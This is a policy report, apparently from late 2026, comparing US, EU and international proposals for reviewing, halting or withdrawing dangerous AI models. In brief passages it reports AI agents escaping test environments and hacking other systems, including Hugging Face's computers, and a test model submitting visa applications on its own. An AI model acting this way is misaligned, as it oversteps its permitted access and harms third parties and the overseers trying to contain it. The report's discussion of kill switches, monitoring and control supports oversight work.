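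The force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, describes its first decisions. The president's science advisers will report on three areas:

- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure;
- biosecurity and other technologies with both civilian and military uses;
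- "model control and accountability".

Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a system for companies to report hacks, jailbreaks and other failures. Clayton will help run a working group on the accord. The first meeting did not cover new laws or rules, though the force's leaders had just warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

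The accord contained no dates until 3 December, when the White House published these (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*):

| What each company has promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| An outside auditor under contract | End of December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for technical controls | End of December 2026 |
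| Minimum standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (a goal, not a firm promise) | End of January 2027 |

Progress has been quick for an arrangement that is only two months old, but the accord does not require a company to delay a model's release if an auditor finds that the company's controls do not work. It also sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, and each company writes its own minimum standards. The company also hires the auditor, who may hesitate to offend a client.

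The promises may still have some legal force. The FTC can act against businesses that deceive their customers, which might include a company that advertised its audits while ignoring them. But the FTC would be punishing a false statement, and could not forbid a dangerous model whose developer had been honest about it.

### The European AI Act, from alert to withdrawal

The European Union wrote its rules earlier. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how European legislators "scrambled" to add generative models to a draft of the AI Act. The final law of 2024 puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Systemic risk is a lower threshold than catastrophic risk because it includes serious damage to public health, security, fundamental rights or society that could spread widely.

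The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Engineers commonly estimate the number as

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. A model with 200 billion values, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the line. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also add a less computationally expensive model if its abilities are equally strong.

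Developers in this category must test their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They do not need prior approval. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. If a model seems dangerous, the procedure can run as follows:

1. **Alert.** A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts sends a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The panel must have reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or belongs in the systemic-risk category, and it must explain why.
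2. **Documents.** The AI Office informs a board of representatives from the member states. The Commission can then demand documents from the developer, including its test results.
3. **Evaluation.** After consulting the board, the AI Office can evaluate the model or have outside experts do so. It can demand access to the running model and, if necessary, its source code.
4. **Commitments.** The developer may offer to reduce the danger. The Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the case.
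5. **Measures.** Otherwise the Commission can request safeguards, or request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer normally has at least ten working days to reply before the Commission decides.
6. **Fines.** A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can investigate after an alert but does not have to, and it can also investigate without one. The alert's main value may be that it puts a warning from a group of scientists on record, so officials who ignored it would later have to explain why.

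Oddly, the wording requires less evidence for requesting a model's withdrawal than for requesting safeguards, a milder measure. The Commission can request safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but it can request a withdrawal if it finds the step "necessary and appropriate". European courts require measures to be proportionate, though, so the Commission would be unwise to have a model withdrawn without an evaluation.

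A developer might also refuse such a request. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the largest fine is €600 million. If the company expected the model to earn €2 billion in Europe, it might be tempted to keep selling the model and pay the fine. Most large companies would probably comply anyway, since open defiance would invite further action and alarm their business customers.

### Whether internal testing is exempt

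The Commission may soon test how far these powers extend. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December, said the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked them how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers think a research exemption puts such tests outside the law (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026).

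The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. A company could therefore argue that a break-in by an unreleased model is a matter for criminal law or a lawsuit by the victim, and that the AI Office has no authority over it.

Among other answers, the Commission could argue that the break-ins to Hugging Face's computers were "testing in real world conditions", which the exemption does not cover. The Act's definition weakens this argument, because it limits such testing to a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody had planned the break-ins.

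The Commission could argue more persuasively from timing. The exemption ends when a model goes on the market, so it does not cover tests of a model already on sale. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins with its main training run, and according to the Act's preamble, developers should manage systemic risks throughout that life. If a company sells a model in Europe, the Commission can reasonably ask how the company contained the model during development. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can finally settle what the Act means.

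Models that developers use only internally are the hardest to regulate. The preamble to the EU AI Act suggests that such use does not count as putting a model on the market if it is not essential to a product and does not affect people's rights. A laboratory that kept its most powerful model for its own research might therefore avoid the Act entirely, even though the model would be just as dangerous if it escaped. The American framework has a similar gap because its 30-day review begins only when a developer plans a release.

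### Speed, secrecy and politics

The American and European arrangements differ in the mistakes they are likely to make.

| | American review and export letters | The accord | The AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges the danger | The NSA, the Commerce Department and other officials | The companies and the auditors they hire | The AI Office, with help from independent experts |
| What can stop a model | A licence requirement aimed at foreign users | Nothing | A request to withdraw it, with fines for refusal |
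| Fastest known or likely action | 90 minutes | Auditors hired by 31 December | Probably weeks or months |
| What the public can read | The order, but not the framework or the letter | The promises and their dates | The law and procedure, but not companies' confidential data |

Speed matters most when a model is already in use and criminals have learned how to misuse it. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission shorten the time a developer has to reply in an emergency, but the AI Office would still need evidence, and it has never ordered a model off the market. If someone published a jailbreak, the US Commerce Department could plausibly act the same night, while the AI Office would probably need at least a week to read the developer's documents.

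The same speed makes a false alarm more likely. American officials acted on one company's report about another's product before Anthropic had seen the officials' detailed concerns. A European developer could dispute such a report before losing its customers. It could also take the Commission to court afterwards, and the judges would expect the Commission to give reasons.

Those differences are especially important if officials might act for political motives. The Defense Department had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February, and the two were still in court over this when the June letter arrived. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the letter. This doesn't prove that the Commerce Department acted out of hostility, and the Center for American Progress accepts that the restrictions may have been legitimate, but it worries that nobody could tell. It argues that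 secret rules could let a president give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse it to the other, or delay a company's product to help a competitor in which his family had invested.

The Commission is also subject to political pressure. Its commissioners are politicians nominated by national governments, and it both enforces the AI Act and negotiates trade with the United States, where the companies it would investigate are based. The scientific panel is more independent, but it can only issue alerts. If the Commission feared American retaliation, it could leave an alert unanswered for months without missing any deadline in the Act.

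Even a successful European withdrawal would apply only in the Union, so the developer could continue to sell the model elsewhere, and a hacker in another country could use it against a European hospital. The American letter had a worldwide effect only because Anthropic could not separate its American users from foreign ones. If developers learn to do so, an American export order will mainly protect Americans from misuse by foreigners, while a European withdrawal will mainly protect Europeans from misuse by people within the Union.

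## Bills in Congress to block dangerous AI models

The US government apparently relied on a law written for exports when it forced Anthropic's models offline in June 2026. By early December, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals for a power designed specifically to block dangerous AI models. Representative Lori Trahan issued a summary of her revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline of their SAFE AI Act the same day and a discussion draft later. Senator Adam Schiff announced his MONITOR Act on 3 December.

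Hashim and colleagues note that all three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. None has become law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then.

The FRONTIER column below gives the terms of the version introduced in July, some of which may change in the revised text.

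| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Licensed private verifiers | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What is covered | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Advanced models, before release | Frontier models, before release or internal use |
| Trigger | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | None needed, because release requires approval | Failure to meet government standards, or unacceptable danger |
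| Power to block | Temporary orders against development, release or internal use | Refusal of approval | Refusal of release, and emergency orders |
| Burden of proof | On the Commerce Secretary | On the developer | Mostly on the developer, who must meet the standards |

### FRONTIER's emergency orders

Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, began with a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July they introduced the shorter FRONTIER Act, which the House referred to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). That bill would still have stopped states from adding their own rules on audits, incident reports and catastrophic risk disclosures. In November Trahan dropped that restriction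 on stronger state laws, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised bill.

Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains the July terms. The 10²⁶ threshold is ten times the European one, and a developer's duties grow with its size:

- Every developer of a frontier model must publish a report on the model's abilities and risks by the time it deploys the model.
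- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit.
- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it must hire a licensed verifier to assess its safety measures continuously.

A company has to pass both thresholds to reach a tier. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion but sold little would therefore escape continuous assessment, although its models might be as dangerous as any other company's.

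The verifier judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a cost-benefit analysis for which the bill prescribes no formula. The bill sets the threshold for a catastrophe quite low, at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a weapon, a serious crime committed by the model without meaningful human oversight, or a loss of control. An unfavourable assessment does not by itself stop the model. The verifier has to alert the Commerce Secretary only if the risk is "imminent", meaning present or impending, and must then do so within 72 hours.

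The Secretary can then issue a provisional order, which expires after 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and expires after 90 days, though the Secretary can renew it on a fresh finding. The developer normally receives notice and a chance to fix the problem first. It can also demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then challenge the order in a federal court in Washington. The penalty for violating an order is up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation is a crime.

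These orders would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could no longer use an export letter for that reason, although it might use one for a different reason. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would receive a copy.

The Foundation for American Innovation called the July bill "unusually promising", but many safety groups want more. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to Senate leaders in September asking for mandatory standards written by the government, compulsory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. The revised FRONTIER Act grants states that freedom but contains no binding federal safety standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation also objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on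 Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the July bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

### Permission under MONITOR and SAFE

Schiff's bill would turn the administration's informal control over releases into a licensing system. As with a new medicine, unresolved doubts would keep a model off the market. Unless the bill provided otherwise, a developer could challenge the denial of a license in court under general federal law, but judges usually defer to agencies on technical questions.

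In September, Schiff had praised the idea of placing "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). The SAFE draft gives a similar job to government employees. They would test a model before the company released it or used it internally, and the model would have to meet government standards. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Testing before internal use would cover models that a laboratory keeps for its own research, which the European AI Act may not cover.

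A developer would also be liable for unintended actions that its models take against third parties. If an AI agent hacked a hospital while looking for computing power, the hospital could seek compensation from the developer, even if nobody had told the agent to attack it. Liability would give the developer a reason to look for dangers that the government's tests miss, but no company could pay for a disaster that killed millions.

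*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that SAFE would include civil penalties and due process for companies. Jacobs describes the emergency power as "targeted", for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", which is close to FRONTIER's standard of imminence. Unlike FRONTIER, SAFE would also apply its ordinary standards to dangers that are not immediate.

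### Limits on the growth of capabilities

SAFE is the first of these bills to address how fast AI improves. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

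The draft leaves CAISI to set the limits. It could limit the length of the software tasks that a company's best model can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. If the limit allowed one doubling every six months, a company whose best model could complete 10-hour tasks in January would be allowed to reach 20 hours in July and 40 hours the following January.

However, a company learns a model's score only after training it, and a single training run might raise the score from 10 hours to 60. CAISI would then have to decide whether the company could keep using a model that had already broken the limit. Computing power is easier to restrict, since a company knows how much it plans to use. But training methods improve. If they become twice as efficient in a year and the company doubles its computing power, the effect is the same as using four times the computing power with the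 old methods. A limit on computing power would therefore need regular adjustment, and CAISI would still have to test the models.

A more modest bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can develop their successors, but would not limit those systems. Rep. Whitesides's office presents it as a response to Pacing the Frontier, a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development.

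Most of SAFE would take effect 18 months after it is signed, although the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If the president signed the bill in March 2027, the standards and growth limits would start in September 2028. Under the AI Futures Project's November forecast, the limits might come after the acceleration in research they are meant to control. Emergency orders are a poor substitute for the limits, because research can speed up for months without any one model posing an immediate danger.

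CAISI would need some of that time to write rules and recruit evaluators. Congress could still bring forward the parts that need little preparation, such as giving evaluators access to the few largest companies, several of which already let CAISI test their models.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

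These thresholds resemble FRONTIER's, but the procedure is very different. FRONTIER lets the Secretary issue an order that the developer can then challenge, while Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court first. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from anything the evaluators had found. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public.

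Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He noted that it did not direct the judge to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model in use. The draft would also bar state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make a halt harder to obtain than it is now.

Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. AI companies could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". If that happened, only Congress could fix it, because the department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

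Anthropic's spokesperson defended the proposals as "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June. New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026) quotes the spokesperson as saying the draft's requirements include testing, publication of the findings, independent evaluation and strong security. After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal lobbying, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. Hashim is critical of the draft but thinks it handles security, escapes from containment and automated AI research better than FRONTIER does.

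After the June letter, Anthropic had reason to want a judge involved. But a court can guard against political abuse even if it hears the case after the halt begins. FRONTIER's 45-day provisional order, followed by a prompt hearing, would limit the damage from a bad decision while still letting the government stop a model that criminals were already using.

### OpenAI's blueprint and other bills

OpenAI had published its own blueprint for a federal law in June. Its main features are a pre-release check that depends on CAISI, assessments by private organisations, and liability for severe harms, with no blanket exemption for companies that follow the rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the check would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. The institute considers liability the hardest part to define,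 because OpenAI stated it as a single principle and left others to turn it into a workable legal standard.

The oldest of these bills is S. 2938, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. To deploy such a model, a developer would have to take part and supply the information officials asked for, or face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The programme would inform Congress about the danger and propose permanent rules, but it would not license models, so a developer that cooperated could release its model even if the test results were bad.

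In September 2026, the two senators pressed for a vote, telling congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). If the bill does not pass by 3 January, it will lapse with the others.

A bill introduced by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Such a switch works on models that run on the developer's own computers, but not on stolen or downloaded copies.

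Senator Bernie Sanders proposed the broadest halt, a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until new federal safety rules exist (Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''*, 2026). The bill would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). Unlike the other proposals, it is a moratorium, so officials would not have to show that any particular model was dangerous.

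### One uncertain model under each proposal

In a hypothetical case, a company with $8 billion in revenue and $15 billion in AI spending trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Evaluators find that it can guide untrained people through most of the steps needed to grow a deadly virus. They know of no plot to use the model this way. Their estimates of the chance that someone will use it to kill 100,000 people in its first year range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20. A three-month delay would cost $3 billion and give the company time to add safeguards that would halve the danger.

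At $10 million a life, the loss would be $1 trillion. Under the halting rule, the expected benefit of the delay is between

0.001 × 0.5 × $1 trillion = $0.5 billion and 0.05 × 0.5 × $1 trillion = $25 billion

The delay is worthwhile if the true probability is above about 1 in 170, which is well within the evaluators' range. The evidence does not settle the matter, so the decision will probably depend on who has the burden of proof.

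Under FRONTIER, the company's verifier would examine the model and might conclude that its benefits did not outweigh its risk. That finding would not stop the release. The verifier would have to alert the Secretary only if the danger were present or impending, and it is doubtful that the danger would meet that standard when nobody is known to be planning an attack. A cautious Secretary might impose a 45-day provisional order, but would then have to justify it at a hearing. The company would probably release the model, perhaps after a short delay.

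Under MONITOR, the regulator could withhold approval to release the model until the company added the safeguards, without having to prove that an attack was likely. The company might still be able to use the model internally, since the approval requirement applies to release.

Once SAFE's main provisions took effect, government evaluators would find the problem before the company's own employees used the model. If the government's standards forbade this kind of help, the company could not deploy the model until it had better safeguards. But during the first 18 months, the Secretary would have only emergency powers, and the company could argue that the danger was not immediate.

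Anthropic's draft would be the least likely to stop the model. The evaluators would have to report it only if they considered the risk imminent. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to prove its case to a judge, who would also have to consider the $3 billion cost of delay. Under the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, the Department of Energy would test the model and record the danger, but the company could then release the model. OpenAI's blueprint would hold the model until a check that depends on CAISI was complete, so the delay would depend on how quickly the agency worked.

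If new intelligence showed that a group already had a virus sample and was waiting for the model, the bills would differ less. The danger would be imminent under FRONTIER and Anthropic's draft, and probably immediate under SAFE. The bills differ most on serious dangers with no known date, which is the kind that forecasters of new technologies usually find.

### Staff, definitions and smaller companies

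A common objection is that the regulator would be too small. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes this objection to the July bill, which would give one new under secretary 180 days to write three sets of rules, including those for licensing verifiers. The bill's sponsors rely on private verifiers to do most of the technical work, and would have the Government Accountability Office report each year on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry.

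The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government testing could be faster and more independent, because there are only about five frontier laboratories. If each released six models a year and each test took ten specialists a month, 25 full-time staff could test them all. Recruiting those specialists would be harder than funding the posts, since AI companies can offer far higher salaries.

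A shortage of staff would delay safe models under MONITOR, as it delayed new medicines before the FDA hired more reviewers. Under FRONTIER, it would leave dangerous models in use because nobody would have prepared the finding needed to stop them.

Vague terms such as "imminent", "unacceptably dangerous" and "meaningful human oversight" cause similar problems, because they leave officials to decide the hardest questions. SAFE's sponsors defend this flexibility, and Jacobs says their proposal "is built to adapt as the technology changes". The best safeguard would be to make the regulator publish its tests and thresholds in general terms before applying them. The July version of FRONTIER is less adaptable in one respect, because it would let officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If better methods made a smaller model just as dangerous, Congress would have to change the law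 to cover it, whereas the European Commission can add such a model to its list.

Smaller companies fear costs that only the largest can afford. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the July FRONTIER bill, answered in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that it covered "only the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models". That addresses the concern about FRONTIER's audits and verifiers, because a start-up would not meet the spending thresholds. SAFE's liability could be harder for a small frontier developer to bear, since one large claim might bankrupt it.

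### Competition with China and the prospects for a law

In September the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said Congress should "not smother American innovation". Trump wrote that fears of AI taking over the world were a hoax, and that President Xi had just announced China would do nothing to hinder AI. Two weeks later Trump signed the voluntary safety accord with six companies, but he has not endorsed any of the three bills.

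The sponsors mostly answer that safety and progress are compatible. Beyer calls his bill a way to reach "an age of responsible AI innovation", and Moran has urged fellow Republicans to support safeguards that still let America move fast. This argument is plausible for a brief delay to fix a known fault, but weaker for SAFE's growth limits, which would deliberately slow the leading American companies while Chinese ones continued.

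FRONTIER's definition of a developer covers any organisation that trains such a model and operates in American or foreign commerce, so the Secretary might be able to stop a Chinese company from offering its model to Americans. But an order could not recall an open model that people had already downloaded, or stop a laboratory in China from training a new one.

Most bills also need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators, and SAFE, the only one of the three with support from both parties, has one Republican sponsor. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which should bring more hearings and perhaps a vote in the House. Trump could still veto a bill for two years after that, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber.

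## Proposals for an international body to halt AI development

No national regulator can stop a laboratory in another country, so some groups have designed agreements to halt dangerous AI development worldwide. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed one international laboratory with a monopoly on the most advanced AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), that would forbid developing such AI anywhere until people can do it safely.

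The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, wants countries to agree now to halt AI development if models come too close to escaping human control. It proposed this Conditional AI Safety Treaty in TIME in late 2024. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes the proposal in more detail.

| | MAGIC | MIRI's draft | Conditional treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
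| Trigger | Training above 10²⁴ operations | Training above 10²⁴ operations, or research towards superintelligence | A finding that a large model poses unacceptable risk |
| Who decides | The consortium | The United States and China, with a technical body | National AI safety institutes |
| Monitoring | Reports from cloud companies and a directory of chips | Inspectors wherever there are more than a few chips | Audits of models and developers, and reports from cloud companies |
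| Enforcement | Member states stop the work | Sanctions, then sabotage or military strikes | Member states pause the work |
| Non-members | No advanced chips, and possible sanctions | No AI chips, and possible strikes | Trade and shared benefits as reasons to join |
| Restarting | The consortium proves its own models safe, then builds stronger ones | The United States and China both agree | The developer satisfies the institutes |

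The threshold of 10²⁴ operations is low. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models that exceeded it, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act in Congress would set a threshold a hundred times higher.

### One laboratory for the world

Hausenloy and colleagues argue that testing a finished model comes too late, because a system might become dangerous during training. They would therefore forbid large training runs everywhere except in one guarded facility, perhaps in a country such as Singapore. Its scientists would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and redesign them until they could prove them safe. They would build stronger models only after that. If the proof failed, they would stop and wait for new evidence.

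Governments would rely first on cloud companies, which already record the size of their customers' training runs. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) adds a second, lower threshold. Between the two thresholds, a company could train a model if it persuaded a regulator certified by MAGIC that the risk was acceptably low. Miotti concedes that nobody yet knows how to provide such evidence. The paper also proposes an emergency "kill switch" with regular drills, in which officials might arrange with OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT for a few minutes.

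The proposed consortium, MAGIC, would set the limits for everyone else while doing the most advanced work itself. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest over nuclear power. MAGIC's researchers could come to trust their own models, and no outside body would have the power to stop them.

Secrecy would also cause problems. A method for getting the same abilities from a smaller model would be useful for safety, but if it leaked, others could use it to make the largest existing models much stronger. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore want the consortium to vet research before sharing it, even with member countries. This is hard to reconcile with their promise that every member would share in the benefits, and they acknowledge the trade-off. They deliberately do not address whether governments would agree to the plan.

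### MIRI's agreement between two powers

MIRI's draft treaty, which has no central laboratory, would control specialised chips, because training a leading model takes thousands of them. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each member would have to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s and place it in a facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.

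Training runs below 10²² operations would need no permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer would have to hand over its code and data for review, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing. Sixteen H100s working at half their top speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would reach the lower threshold in about a week and the upper one in about two years.

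Those two years would shrink as training methods improved. In a 2026 conference paper with the same title as the draft, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After four years it would be one eighty-first of the original amount, and the 16 chips would need nine days instead of two years. The draft therefore also bans research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips, and ways of training a model across many small, scattered groups of chips. Work on narrow uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

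To enforce the research ban, officials would interview scientists, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers. Watching 5,000 people is feasible, but tens of thousands more attend the main AI conferences, and only a few of them might be needed to develop a new method.

The decision-making rules are weaker than the technical ones. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would act by consensus. A surprise inspection of a suspected site would need the Council's approval, so as the text stands either country could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which MIRI used as a model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's own council votes to block it. Either country could also veto lowering the computing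 thresholds as methods improved. The head of the technical body could lower them alone, but only for thirty days.

A country that left the agreement would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for ending the halt, including a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (making systems pursue the goals people intend) and broad agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence. They think this might take decades.

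### A promise to stop later

The conditional treaty would be much less burdensome at first, because development would continue until public AI safety institutes found a danger. The institutes would examine each model above a computing threshold during training, and accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and management. The rules would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and they would not exempt an international laboratory like MAGIC.

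Scholefield and colleagues leave the burden of proof unclear. They want the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but require a pause only if the institutes determine that it does. Inconclusive tests would therefore stop a model under the first wording but not under the second. They also do not say what happens if the American institute approves a model and the Chinese one finds its risk unacceptable. In early 2025 China had no single official institute, only several organisations doing similar work.

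In TIME, the Observatory gave an example of an acceptable risk: a 0.002 per cent (1 in 50,000) chance a year of losing control of a model, which it described as the limit for nuclear reactors. If loss of control killed all 8 billion people, that limit would allow 160,000 expected deaths a year from a single model. A reactor accident could never kill so many people, so a limit that suits reactors is far too loose for AI models. The institutes also could not measure such a small risk. Britain's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

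Scher and colleagues object to waiting at all. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability, and that once a model has done so, governments must control every use of it as well as the training of new models. The Observatory replies that an immediate pause would give up large benefits and find little political support, while a treaty agreed in advance could take effect quickly. The choice between these approaches depends partly on whether warning signs appear before the danger does, which capability tests can only partly establish.

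### What the nuclear inspectors can do

All three groups use the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a precedent. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the agency verify that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Operators declare their stocks of uranium and plutonium, and inspectors compare the records with their own measurements. According to MIRI's draft, the agency monitors more than 700 facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. The agency aims to notice quickly if a country diverts about 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for one bomb.

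The IAEA cannot forbid a country to enrich uranium. If inspectors find a violation, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006. States have sometimes used force instead. The United States and Israel reportedly sabotaged Iranian centrifuges with the Stuxnet computer worm around 2010, and both bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The IAEA can therefore track nuclear programs, but it relies on powerful states to halt them. MIRI's draft would give inspectors a power the IAEA lacks, to refuse permission for a training run before it started.

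In some respects chips are easier to control than uranium. Many countries have uranium deposits, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Owners also replace AI chips every few years, so a hidden stock would lose much of its value, whereas plutonium remains usable for thousands of years.

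It is much harder to check what a chip is doing. Highly enriched uranium is still highly enriched when an inspector arrives, but an operator can switch a chip from answering customers' questions to training a new model, then back again. Inspectors could limit this by connecting the chips with slow cables, because training currently needs much faster links than running a finished model. They could also measure electricity use or repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results match. Monitors built into the chips would be less intrusive, but MIRI expected in 2025 that secure ones would take two to five years to develop.

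Algorithms have no real counterpart in the IAEA's work. A scientist can carry a new training method across a border in her head, and a thief can copy a model without removing the original. Better algorithms also cut the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability by two-thirds every year, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb doesn't fall at that rate.

### Bodies that assess but cannot halt

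Governments have so far created international bodies that can study the dangers of AI but cannot inspect laboratories or order anyone to stop development. The British government commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. The January 2025 edition, which had contributors from 33 countries, reported that experts disagreed about how likely humans were to lose control of AI, and that some believed the result could be human extinction. The United Nations promised its own scientific panel in 2024, and the General Assembly established one with 40 members in 2025.

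Scholefield and colleagues cite the view that countries needed a shared scientific understanding before they could make progress on climate change. That understanding was not enough by itself. The UN's climate panel has reported to governments since 1990, but yearly emissions are much higher now. The AI panels could still help a conditional treaty. If national institutes disagreed about a model, an international panel could publish its own judgement, and a government that ignored it would at least have to explain why.

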